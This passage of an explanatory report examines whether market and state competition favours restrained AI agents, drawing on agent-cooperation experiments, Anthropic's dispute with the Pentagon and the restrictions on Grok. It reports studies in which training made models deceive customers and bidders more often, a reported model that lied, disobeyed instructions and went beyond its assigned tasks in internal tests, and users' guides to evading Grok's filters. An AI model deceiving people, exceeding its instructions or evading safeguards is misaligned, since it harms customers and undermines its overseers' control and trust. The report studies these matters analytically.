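The published figures allow a rough estimate of how one Qwen agent would do in a population of Gemini agents when the risk is 90%. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent met the target in 11 of 30 games across all risk levels. At that success rate, each player has about a 43% chance of keeping its remaining units. A Gemini agent has 20 units left and keeps 8.6 on average, while the Qwen agent has 22 left and keeps 9.5.

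In a population of six, every Gemini agent is at the Qwen agent's table, so Qwen always looks like the better model. In a population of 30, the Qwen agent still harms the other agents at every table it joins, but a given Gemini agent shares a table with it in only 5 of 29 games. The Gemini agent earns 20 in each of the other games, which raises its average to about 18. Even with seven agents, the Gemini average is 10.5, above Qwen's 9.5.

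This is an effect of population size, because the tables do not compete over time. Agents copy other agents and change seats at random, so no new table inherits a successful table's mix of models. With only one table, F is zero and the group benefit does not affect the comparison, since everyone at the table shares it. Adding agents at other tables makes the benefit matter again. A test of group selection itself would keep the population at 30 and copy whole tables. Willis's groups also dissolve after each game, so group selection there is only weak.

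The calculation can still help a firm decide how to choose which agents to copy. A firm that ranks agents within a single team and copies the top earner recreates the six-agent case, and may select the agent that does the most harm to its team. If the firm compares agents across many teams, each agent's score also reflects its effect on the teams it joins. Huynh and colleagues caution that the winning model can change if selection is weak or if one of the five models is missing.

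### When partners can retaliate

Zúñiga Bolívar's findings seem to conflict with the collapse in groups of 64. He asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt for each model. He then simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each type. Types that earned more were more likely to replace others, and each run continued until one type had taken over completely. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

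Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the number of agents or the method of selection explains the difference. A third possible explanation is that his agents could retaliate more precisely than Willis's. They played 1,000 rounds against the same partner, so each agent knew who had cheated it. An aggressive agent written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.89 points a round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative agents averaged 2.98 each. An individual agent therefore scored more by cooperating, and cooperation could spread without competition between groups. In Willis's games, agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had contributed, so they could not punish one offender without punishing everyone.

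Some of the apparent conflict has also disappeared. Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts his results with a claim in Willis and colleagues' work that newer models make outcomes worse, but the current version of their paper compares three recent models and makes no claim about older ones.

His cooperative agents were vulnerable to mistakes. When each action had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations. Aggressive agents also benefited when a model criticised and rewrote its own strategies. In populations that began with eight aggressive agents out of 12, aggressive agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over in 12% of runs with the basic prompt and 59% after the rewriting. If restraint succeeds because aggressive agents use poor strategies, it may stop succeeding when those strategies improve.

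### Rivalry without selection

Agents can also become more or less cooperative when nothing reproduces. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. In the first there were no teams, and each agent tried to get the highest personal score. In the second there were two teams of three, and agents played only against the other team for the highest team score. In the third they played against teammates as well as rivals, and aimed for both a high team score and a high personal score. These are the shares of moves on which they cooperated:

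| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the tournament that combined teammates and rivals, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. They were also more willing to cooperate in the first round of a match, when they did not know which team the opponent belonged to. Tonini and Galke attribute the increase to pressure from the rival team. But the prompt for this tournament also asked for a high team score, and agents may have cooperated for that reason. A tournament with team goals and no rival team would distinguish the two explanations. No strategy gained or lost copies through selection, so the result shows how agents respond to rivalry but not which agents would remain in the population under it.

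### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, groups form by chance and last for one game. Real firms keep their agents together for years and can copy a rival's policy. Models by Traulsen and Nowak and others show that how long groups last and how much they copy each other can decide the outcome, but none of the experiments with large populations varies either factor. Kumar's societies, each with a single set of rules, are the most similar to firms.

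The simulated games also have no buyers. Their rules set the payoff for each action, and so largely determine how much an agent loses by showing restraint. In a market, that loss depends on whether customers notice that an agent asked before spending their money, and whether they like it. The loss could be large, zero or negative, and we can't measure it with a simulated game.

The experiments also leave out courts and regulators. In one version, Vallinder and Hughes let agents pay to punish one another. This made the Claude agents richer on average and the Gemini agents poorer, because the Gemini agents punished each other in 14% of encounters. Unlike this kind of private revenge, law can fine the firm behind an agent and protect people outside the group. Cooperation within a group can harm those outsiders. For example, Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents from different firms might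 cooperate to fix prices. A constrained agent that refused to join them would count as a defector in most of these games.

Finally, the experiments mostly select prompts, strategies or attitudes, which are easy to replace. But Huynh and colleagues let whole models compete, and their results suggest that trained habits are harder to change. Two rewordings of the rules hardly changed how much four of the five models contributed. Even when the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, three models still contributed about a fair share or more at both 10% and 90% risk. A limit trained into a model's weights may therefore survive changes of prompt that would erase a written instruction. But a developer can also train the limit out of the next version, which none of these experiments allows for.

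## Judging selection among developers in a market

In a market, the choices of customers, investors and staff determine how much a developer gains or loses by restraining its agents. An analyst has to infer the size of that gain or loss by looking at which developers grow.

A developer usually applies the same limits to every copy of an agent, so group separation F is close to 1 and the rule bF > c becomes b > c. The analyst therefore needs only the difference b − c, which is how much faster a fully constrained developer grows than a similar developer without constraints. If constrained developers hold half the market and have a yearly growth factor of 1.05, while the rest have 0.95, b − c is 0.1 and the constrained share rises from 50% to 52.5% in a year. The hard parts are choosing what to count as growth and finding developers that are similar enough to compare.

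### Measures of a developer's fitness

| Measure | What it captures | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers will pay | A price rise looks like growth, and government contracts may follow politics |
| Usage share | How much work the agents do | A count of users gives a casual visitor the same weight as a large firm |
| Compute | Capacity to run and train agents | Developers order it years ahead, so it reflects investors' hopes |
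| Talent | Where skilled staff choose to work | Pay and location may matter more than the employer's rules |
| Imitation | Which practices rivals adopt | Rivals seldom disclose what they copied, and may leave out the constraint |

Counting tokens instead of users tends to overstate how well careful agents are doing, because they often write more. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for errors, a token count would have shown 42% growth even though the numbers of agents and answers stayed the same.

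The measures can also move in opposite directions. A developer whose agents refuse many requests might lose free users but gain business customers, so its usage share falls while its revenue rises. Usage is the better measure for estimating how many actions unconstrained agents will take next year, and compute is better for estimating which developers will train the next models. Analysts should choose a measure before looking at the figures, because they can usually find one that supports whichever conclusion they prefer.

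### Constraint or capability

Fast growth at a developer that stresses safety does not show that customers reward restraint. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as focused on safety and also sells some of the most capable agents, so customers may choose it for either reason. The following invented market shows how misleading such growth can be.

| Developer | Agents | Capability | Share now | Growth factor | Share next year |
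|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constrained | High | 40% | 1.3 | 45.2% |
| B | Constrained | Low | 10% | 0.9 | 7.8% |
| C | Unconstrained | High | 10% | 1.4 | 12.2% |
| D | Unconstrained | Low | 40% | 1.0 | 34.8% |

The constrained share rises from 50% to 53%. But A grows more slowly than C, and B more slowly than D, so at equal capability the constraint reduces growth by 0.1. The constraint spreads only because the largest constrained developer happens to be highly capable. If high capability had been equally common among constrained and unconstrained developers, the constrained share would have fallen to 47.8%.

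Comparing developers of equal capability shows the effect of the limits themselves, but not the effect of restraint on capability. If B is weak because its engineers spend half their time on safety tests, that weakness is an effect of constraint that the comparison misses. To estimate the full effect of a policy of restraint, the analyst must also count any capability the developer lost or gained because of the policy.

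Four developers are also too few to separate the effect of constraint from the effects of price, brand and luck. A developer could get better evidence by randomly assigning customers to the same model with or without a limit, then comparing renewal rates. This would measure the private cost c well but reveal little about b, because both groups of customers deal with the same company and respond to the same reputation.

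### Experiments in which deception wins customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, held capability nearly constant by comparing each model with a retrained version of itself. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

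Another model checked the messages against the source material. These are the results for training with comments:

| Task | Model | Win rate against original model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
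| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales text, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods.

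The experiment is weaker evidence that honesty is a competitive disadvantage. If the trained Llama had lost every sale for which it made a misleading claim, its win rate would still have been about 53%, so most of its advantage must have come from better writing. A developer could have removed the false pitches and kept much of the gain, if the checking model had found them all. The same calculation for Llama's campaign statements gives 48%, so false claims could account for the whole advantage there.

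Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, found something similar in agents that bid for contracts. Each of 50 scenarios had a client's request and a private profile of what each of two bidders could really do. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' statements. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Six models went through this process, with the following results when their instructions did not mention deception:

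| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

Agents came to misstate their abilities more often, and they won far more contracts. But they had already lied in most sessions when they were winning almost nothing, so lying alone can't explain the improvement. They may have learned to write better bids.

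Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty as the agents revised their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this guidance, but that does not show that the market rewarded restraint, because the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without guidance. Honesty-guided strategies also transferred less well. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contracts with an honesty-guided strategy and all of them with a strategy it had developed under guidance to deceive.

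The paper calls deception evolutionarily stable, which means a population of deceivers could resist a few honest newcomers. A single revision by each agent can't test that. The clients also had no memory of past bidders, so no agent could lose business through a bad reputation.

Repeat buyers may still be easy to cheat. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied services such as repairs, where customers can't tell whether they needed what they paid for. When AI buyers and sellers met only once, the market often broke down because sellers offered deals that buyers could expect to lose money on. Over repeated rounds, sellers cut their prices and buyers returned, but fraud stayed widespread because buyers judged mostly by price. Individual sellers also attracted the vast majority of buyers. Market share can therefore shift quickly in such a market without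 any of it going to honest sellers.

### How competition changes firms' own choices

El and Zou's models became less truthful even though no developer lost a customer. Real firms may also relax their limits because they expect to lose business if they don't, and relaxing limits for that reason counts as transmission rather than selection.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such choices for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed.

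To see why, suppose that a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the firms' combined speed. A firm that speeds up by 1% improves its chance by about 0.5% if it has one equal rival and by about 0.9% if it has nine, so speed becomes the better investment as the number of rivals grows.

A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it. A firm's spending on safety therefore protects its rivals as much as itself, but competition between developers does not reward the firm for protecting them. Firms can also keep racing when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they will suffer from a bad outcome anyway, so they may as well try to win. In the model, this happens once the number of firms passes a critical value.

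That critical value also determines whether it is wise to limit firms' resources, for example by restricting their access to computer chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical value, but safer if the number is below it, because firms then use part of the extra resources for safety. A limit on chips could therefore lower safety in a market with few developers. The critical value depends on how firms value winning and how they rate the danger. Outsiders can't observe either, so they can't tell from the model which side of the critical value today's market is on.

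Restraint can have a benefit that market shares would not reveal. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry, and so they slow down too, even though the committed firm may gain no share. Firms that can't make such a commitment on their own may ask for regulation that binds everyone, since antitrust law limits what they can agree among themselves.

### What a delay costs: GPT-6.1 Astra

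OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites reports that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. By withholding it, OpenAI gave up a large expected improvement, especially in work without human help. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

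The planned launch and the next one were therefore less than two months apart. Suppose a developer's usage grows by 5% a month with its old model and would have grown by 8% with the new one. A one-month delay leaves usage 2.8% lower than it would have been, and a two-month delay leaves it 5.5% lower. If growth then returns to the rate it would have had without the delay, the percentage gap in usage stays the same. The gap closes if customers switch back easily, and widens if early users make a product better or harder to leave.

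Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each choose whether to deploy now or test for another period. The first to deploy gains a larger market share. Its users supply data for improving the product, its engineers may work faster with the better model, and customers who have adapted their work to one agent find it hard to switch. If this advantage is large enough, both firms deploy too early, even though their combined profits would be higher if they waited. Each may also deploy early only because it expects the other to.

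Waiting to deploy can also benefit a firm. If two firms use similar technology, the second to deploy learns for free from the first whether it is safe. When the second firm's own tests are imprecise, this information may be worth more than the market share it loses by waiting. In the model, a moderate risk can lead both firms to wait even though their joint profit would be higher if they deployed immediately.

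OpenAI's loss was probably small by these standards. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, so its customers still had recent models. A rule that delayed every model by a month would cause a larger loss, because the developer would always be a month behind. An analyst could look for customers who left in October and did not return in November, but would have to allow for rivals' releases in those weeks.

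The case is also a poor test of restraint in general, because many customers would have disliked the behaviour that worried OpenAI. A business that gives an agent access to some applications does not want it to open others without permission, so keeping such a model off the market may protect revenue. Shelving a model that customers loved but that harmed other people would be a much harder test of what a developer is willing to lose.

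### Competition and trust in human firms

The best evidence that competition between firms can favour cooperation comes from human workers. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, published in 2018, asked whether people in more competitive industries are more likely to say that most people can be trusted. They used four kinds of data:

- **American workers.** Among 614 workers in 2004, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. When the 50 largest firms' share of an industry's sales was ten percentage points lower, the share of trusting workers was 1.9 points higher, after allowing for income, education and other differences.
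- **Banking reform.** American states let in banks from other states at different times, which made credit easier to get and led to many new firms. Trust did not change for about three years and then began to rise. The researchers' preferred estimate is 1.6 points for every year after the reform.
- **German workers.** The study followed 6,447 people between 2003 and 2013. Those who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting, and those who moved the other way became less so. Joseph Henrich calculates in ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021) that moving from an industry with three firms to one with four raises the chance of a trusting answer by about four points.
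- **A laboratory game.** Pairs of students in Paris could each put up to ten euros into a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. With no competition, median contributions began near two euros and fell below one. When a pair was paid from the pool only if it matched or beat a rival pair, contributions rose above six. Afterwards 67% of the competing students gave a trusting answer, compared with 51% of the others.

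The banking reforms and the German data make it unlikely that the pattern arises because trusting people choose competitive industries, but they don't show that selection between firms caused the rise in trust. Francois argues in *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018) that employers who can't get their staff to cooperate tend to lose to those who can. But the study did not test whether cooperative firms survived more often or whether other firms copied them. In the laboratory, no pair died out or left successors, and the new rule changed which contributions were profitable. Under that rule, if everyone else contributes ten euros, a student who contributes less gets nothing from the pool. Oliver Scott Curry made this objection in a comment quoted in Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018), saying that almost any theory of cooperation predicts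 more of it when the rewards for it increase.

In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) came closer to selection by removing the lowest-earning groups from a similar game. Contributions became very high, though players may have been responding to the threat of removal. Whether people compete within their group or against other groups also seems to matter. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) found that people who competed with members of their own group became less trustworthy than people who competed with other groups.

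For AI developers, these results suggest only that competition should favour agents that cooperate with others in the same firm, for instance by not sabotaging another team's work to improve their own scores, because the firm captures the benefit. Such agents could still deceive a customer together, as colleagues who trust each other can. In the Paris game, seeing rivals contribute raised students' trust as much as seeing partners contribute, which hints at a wider effect. However, an agent may not carry what it learns at work into other settings, as people do.

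### When buyers reward constraint

Trust between a developer and its buyers supports constraint if the buyers can observe the constraint and would themselves bear the harm it prevents. Suppose an unconstrained agent causes an average of $100 of harm a year, and a constrained one prevents this harm but costs $30 more. A buyer who would suffer all the harm is $70 better off with the constrained agent. If $80 of the harm falls on other people, the buyer saves only $20 and is $10 better off without the constraint.

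The experiments by El and Zou and by Ying mostly concern harm to people other than the buyer. A firm that buys a sales agent profits when the agent exaggerates, and its customers bear the harm. The harm from GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults fell more on the buyer, since an agent that exceeds its instructions endangers the person who gave them. The two sets of evidence are compatible, because buyers can punish agents that disobey them and still reward agents that deceive others.

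Competition works much better when buyers have some record of sellers' past behaviour. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* describes earlier experiments in which competition made sellers in an online market more trustworthy, especially when buyers could see feedback about them. In another experiment, even minimal information about past behaviour largely removed the problem of cheating. Such records help with frequent faults, such as agents spending money without asking. They help less with rare failures, because a careless developer may have a perfect record for years.

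Sellers can also fake constraint. In the example, suppose every seller who claims to offer constrained agents charges the extra $30, and buyers cannot check the claim. Paying the extra $30 is worthwhile as long as more than 30% of the claims are true. But a seller who lies keeps the $30 as profit and can use it to grow. Once fewer than 30% are true, buyers stop paying the extra, and honest sellers must either absorb the cost or give up the constraint. For some time, therefore, developers that promise restraint may gain market share while the share of agents that are actually constrained falls.

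| | Buyers can check the constraint | Buyers can't check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls on the buyer** | Competition favours it, as with an agent that asks before it spends the buyer's money | Competition favours it until fakers spread, as with a promise to keep the buyer's data private |
| **Harm falls on others** | Competition works against it unless someone makes the buyer pay, as with a sales agent that won't mislead customers | Competition works against it, as with an agent that refuses a deception nobody would discover |

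Business buyers are better placed than consumers to move a constraint into the first column. They can test an agent on their own records, demand logs of its actions and write limits into contracts. An insurer that covers a firm for harm its agents do to others has a reason to charge less if those agents are constrained, which gives the firm a financial interest in protecting people who are not its customers. A developer's staff can also penalise it by leaving or refusing to work on a product, and they often know whether a promised limit exists.

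Buyers give up nothing by saying in a survey that they want safe agents. There is better evidence when a buyer pays more for a limit or accepts a slower agent because of it, an insurer changes a premium, or an engineer takes a lower salary to work under stricter rules. Each of these choices gives an amount of money to compare with the private cost of restraint, and each should be checked against what the same people do when a more capable unconstrained agent becomes available.

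## Judging selection among states

A government can act faster than customers to make restraint more or less of a disadvantage for developers, because it both buys AI agents and makes the law that governs them. It therefore helps to decide which firms grow. Governments also compete with one another for developers, investment and military advantage, and in that competition each government is a group whose share of the world's agents can rise or fall.

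A limit is profitable for a firm when the expected penalties it avoids exceed the sales it loses. Suppose a limit costs a developer $200 million a year in sales, and developers without it run a 20% risk each year of a $600 million fine. They expect to lose $120 million a year, so the constrained firm is worse off. At a 40% risk they expect to lose $240 million, and the constrained firm is better off. Governments can also penalise firms that have the limit, and in 2026 they penalised both firms with limits and firms without them.

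### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense did not at first treat these limits as a security problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

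That autumn the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

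On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency production powers to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

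The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, and two courts have reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the orders, and the designation under a law on military information systems, were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Lin had found that Anthropic can't alter a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before installing it.

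The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

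### What the dispute cost

The contract brought in at most $100 million a year, under 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of roughly $14 billion in February, according to Particle News. The wider orders threatened far more revenue because they frightened other customers. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that the full measures would remove 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

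By June, however, annualised revenue had risen to $47 billion. That is poor evidence that a government can't hurt a constrained developer, because Lin had suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, after four weeks. Claude's abilities may also explain the growth. In October Anthropic still warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

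Rivals gained the Pentagon's business after the break. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours, and by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). It is less clear whether unconstrained agents replaced constrained ones, because OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo. If he was right, the department selected against restraint, but otherwise it may only have replaced one constrained supplier with another.

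It is also unclear how much of the penalty was for the limits. Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so any developer that kept the two limits stood to lose the Pentagon's business. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the wider ban was punishment for speaking to the press. If so, a developer that kept the same limits quietly would have lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept the other agencies and contractors, and counting Anthropic's whole loss as the private cost of restraint would overstate that cost. The appeals court's majority instead accepted that the department was worried about the product, which would make most of the loss a cost of the limits.

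Government agencies also differed in what they selected for. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, so some agencies wanted its abilities despite the dispute.

The September ruling may matter more to other developers than the money did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If so, every developer that sells to the military has to weigh the risk of a similar designation when deciding whether to keep a limit. The limits are also easy to drop. They are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's copies, so a signature could remove them from every copy in a day.

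### The restrictions on Grok

Governments penalised Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for having too few limits. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could tell Grok to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material.

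Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), their attorneys general argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok.

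The financial effect is easier to see than the effect on users. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) attributes the whole sum to Grok. InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, says it covers pending claims, including some about Grok. The $530 million is therefore an upper limit on what SpaceX then expected the Grok claims to cost, and it predates the suits by Virginia and Oregon. The national blocks were probably too short for Grok to lose many users.

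Rivals had little reason to change because, according to InternetUA, ChatGPT and Claude already refused such requests. The penalties on Grok therefore supported a limit that most of the market had adopted.

The clearest response came from xAI itself, which restricted image generation in January. In the Price equation, this change counts as transmission rather than selection. It was also incomplete, as WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, and users were publishing guides to evading the filters. Around the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner said he had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

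### Who bears the limit

The two disputes differ in whom the limit restrains. Claude's terms restrained the Pentagon's own staff. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche welcomed the decision because, he said, operational control belonged to the president and the department, not to a technology company (CGTN, 2026). With Grok, governments were protecting citizens from a product that officials did not depend on.

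This suggests that governments tend to punish limits on their own conduct and to demand limits on what firms do to the public. Two disputes can't establish this pattern, but the EU AI Act fits it. The Act restricts many commercial and public uses of AI, yet exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An analyst could test the pattern by checking whether a government that limits facial recognition in shops accepts the same limits for its police.

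### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect

Two theories make opposite predictions about how competition between states affects restraint. In a race to the bottom, developers, capital and military advantage move to the states with the fewest limits, and other states relax their rules to keep up. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus gives a similar warning that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that the concern exists but not that any developer has moved.

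Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the opposite process in 2012 and named it the Brussels effect. Firms must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Their home governments may then adopt similar rules, sometimes because exporters want local competitors to bear the same costs. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, a political preference for strict rules, a target of regulation that can't easily move (such as consumers), and a product that is costly to make in separate versions.

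The conditions under which each process is likely can be set side by side:

| | Race to the bottom | Brussels effect |
|---|---|---|
| A rule applies according to | Where the developer works | Where the customers are |
| The strict market is | Small enough to abandon | Too large to abandon |
| Separate versions are | Cheap | Expensive |
| Enforcement is | Weak | Reliable |
| States compete mainly by | Speed or force | Trade |

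The cost of separate versions matters especially for AI. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, a quarter of it in a market with strict rules, and following those rules costs 2% of revenue in each market where the developer applies them. Leaving the strict market would lose the developer $2.5 billion in revenue. Following the rules everywhere would cost $200 million. Following them only in the strict market would cost $50 million, plus the cost of maintaining a second version. A single standard is therefore cheaper only if the second version costs more than $150 million.

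Training a separate frontier model might cost that much, but a filter that checks the user's location costs far less. So limits that developers build into a model's training, and tests they run before release, may spread from a strict market to the rest of the world, while limits on outputs and terms of use are more likely to apply only in that market. In January, X said it would stop Grok's account on X worldwide from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, but would block the generation of such images only where they were illegal. Anthropic also varied its terms by customer. Its terms for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations.

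### Current rules in Europe, the United States and China

The EU AI Act meets several of Bradford's conditions. It applies to any developer that places a system on the EU market, so developers cannot avoid it by moving abroad. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

Its timetable is less favourable to a Brussels effect. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay partly to help European firms compete and partly because technical standards were not ready. Only the first reason fits a race to the bottom. After a scandal, the same amendments also banned AI tools that undress people in images, with effect from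 early December 2026.

Enforcement is the condition most in doubt. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has, and treats the Commission's Grok investigation as a test of the Digital Services Act. If the Commission can't act effectively against sexual images of children, developers have little reason to expect it to enforce more contested limits, and even less to apply those limits worldwide.

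The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and its states have filled part of the gap. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York then passed a similar law modelled partly on California's, which was easy to copy because it is public. Bradford describes this kind of copying between governments.

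Competition between countries pushes the other way, because it has become a reason to suppress differences among American states. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American firms in the race with foreign rivals. If the challenges succeed, the group separation F between American states will fall. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) describes the suits by Virginia and Oregon, which show that states can still penalise missing limits through the courts.

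China is strict about some aspects of AI, although it is often described as the permissive rival. Since 2023, developers have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. The services may not produce content that threatens state power. Since September 2025, developers have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules do not cover services offered only outside mainland China, so a Chinese firm can export agents with fewer limits than it must apply at home.

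A Chinese agent might therefore refuse a political question that an American one would answer, and accept a military task that the American one would refuse. Because both agents would be constrained in different ways, an analyst judging selection among states has to track one specific limit, such as refusing to make sexual images of real people, rather than rank countries from lax to strict.

None of these rule changes yet demonstrates selection between states. A government that relaxes its rules because it fears losing developers is changing its own trait. Evidence of selection would be developers, computing power or users moving between states because of a rule. Europe's small share of leading developers is not such evidence, because its share was already small before the AI Act.

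### Why states are hard units of selection

States are few and rarely disappear, so selection among them depends heavily on luck and copying. States copy selectively. A government can copy the text of a European law without paying for regulators to enforce it, or copy the Pentagon's contract terms without having courts that could overrule the government.

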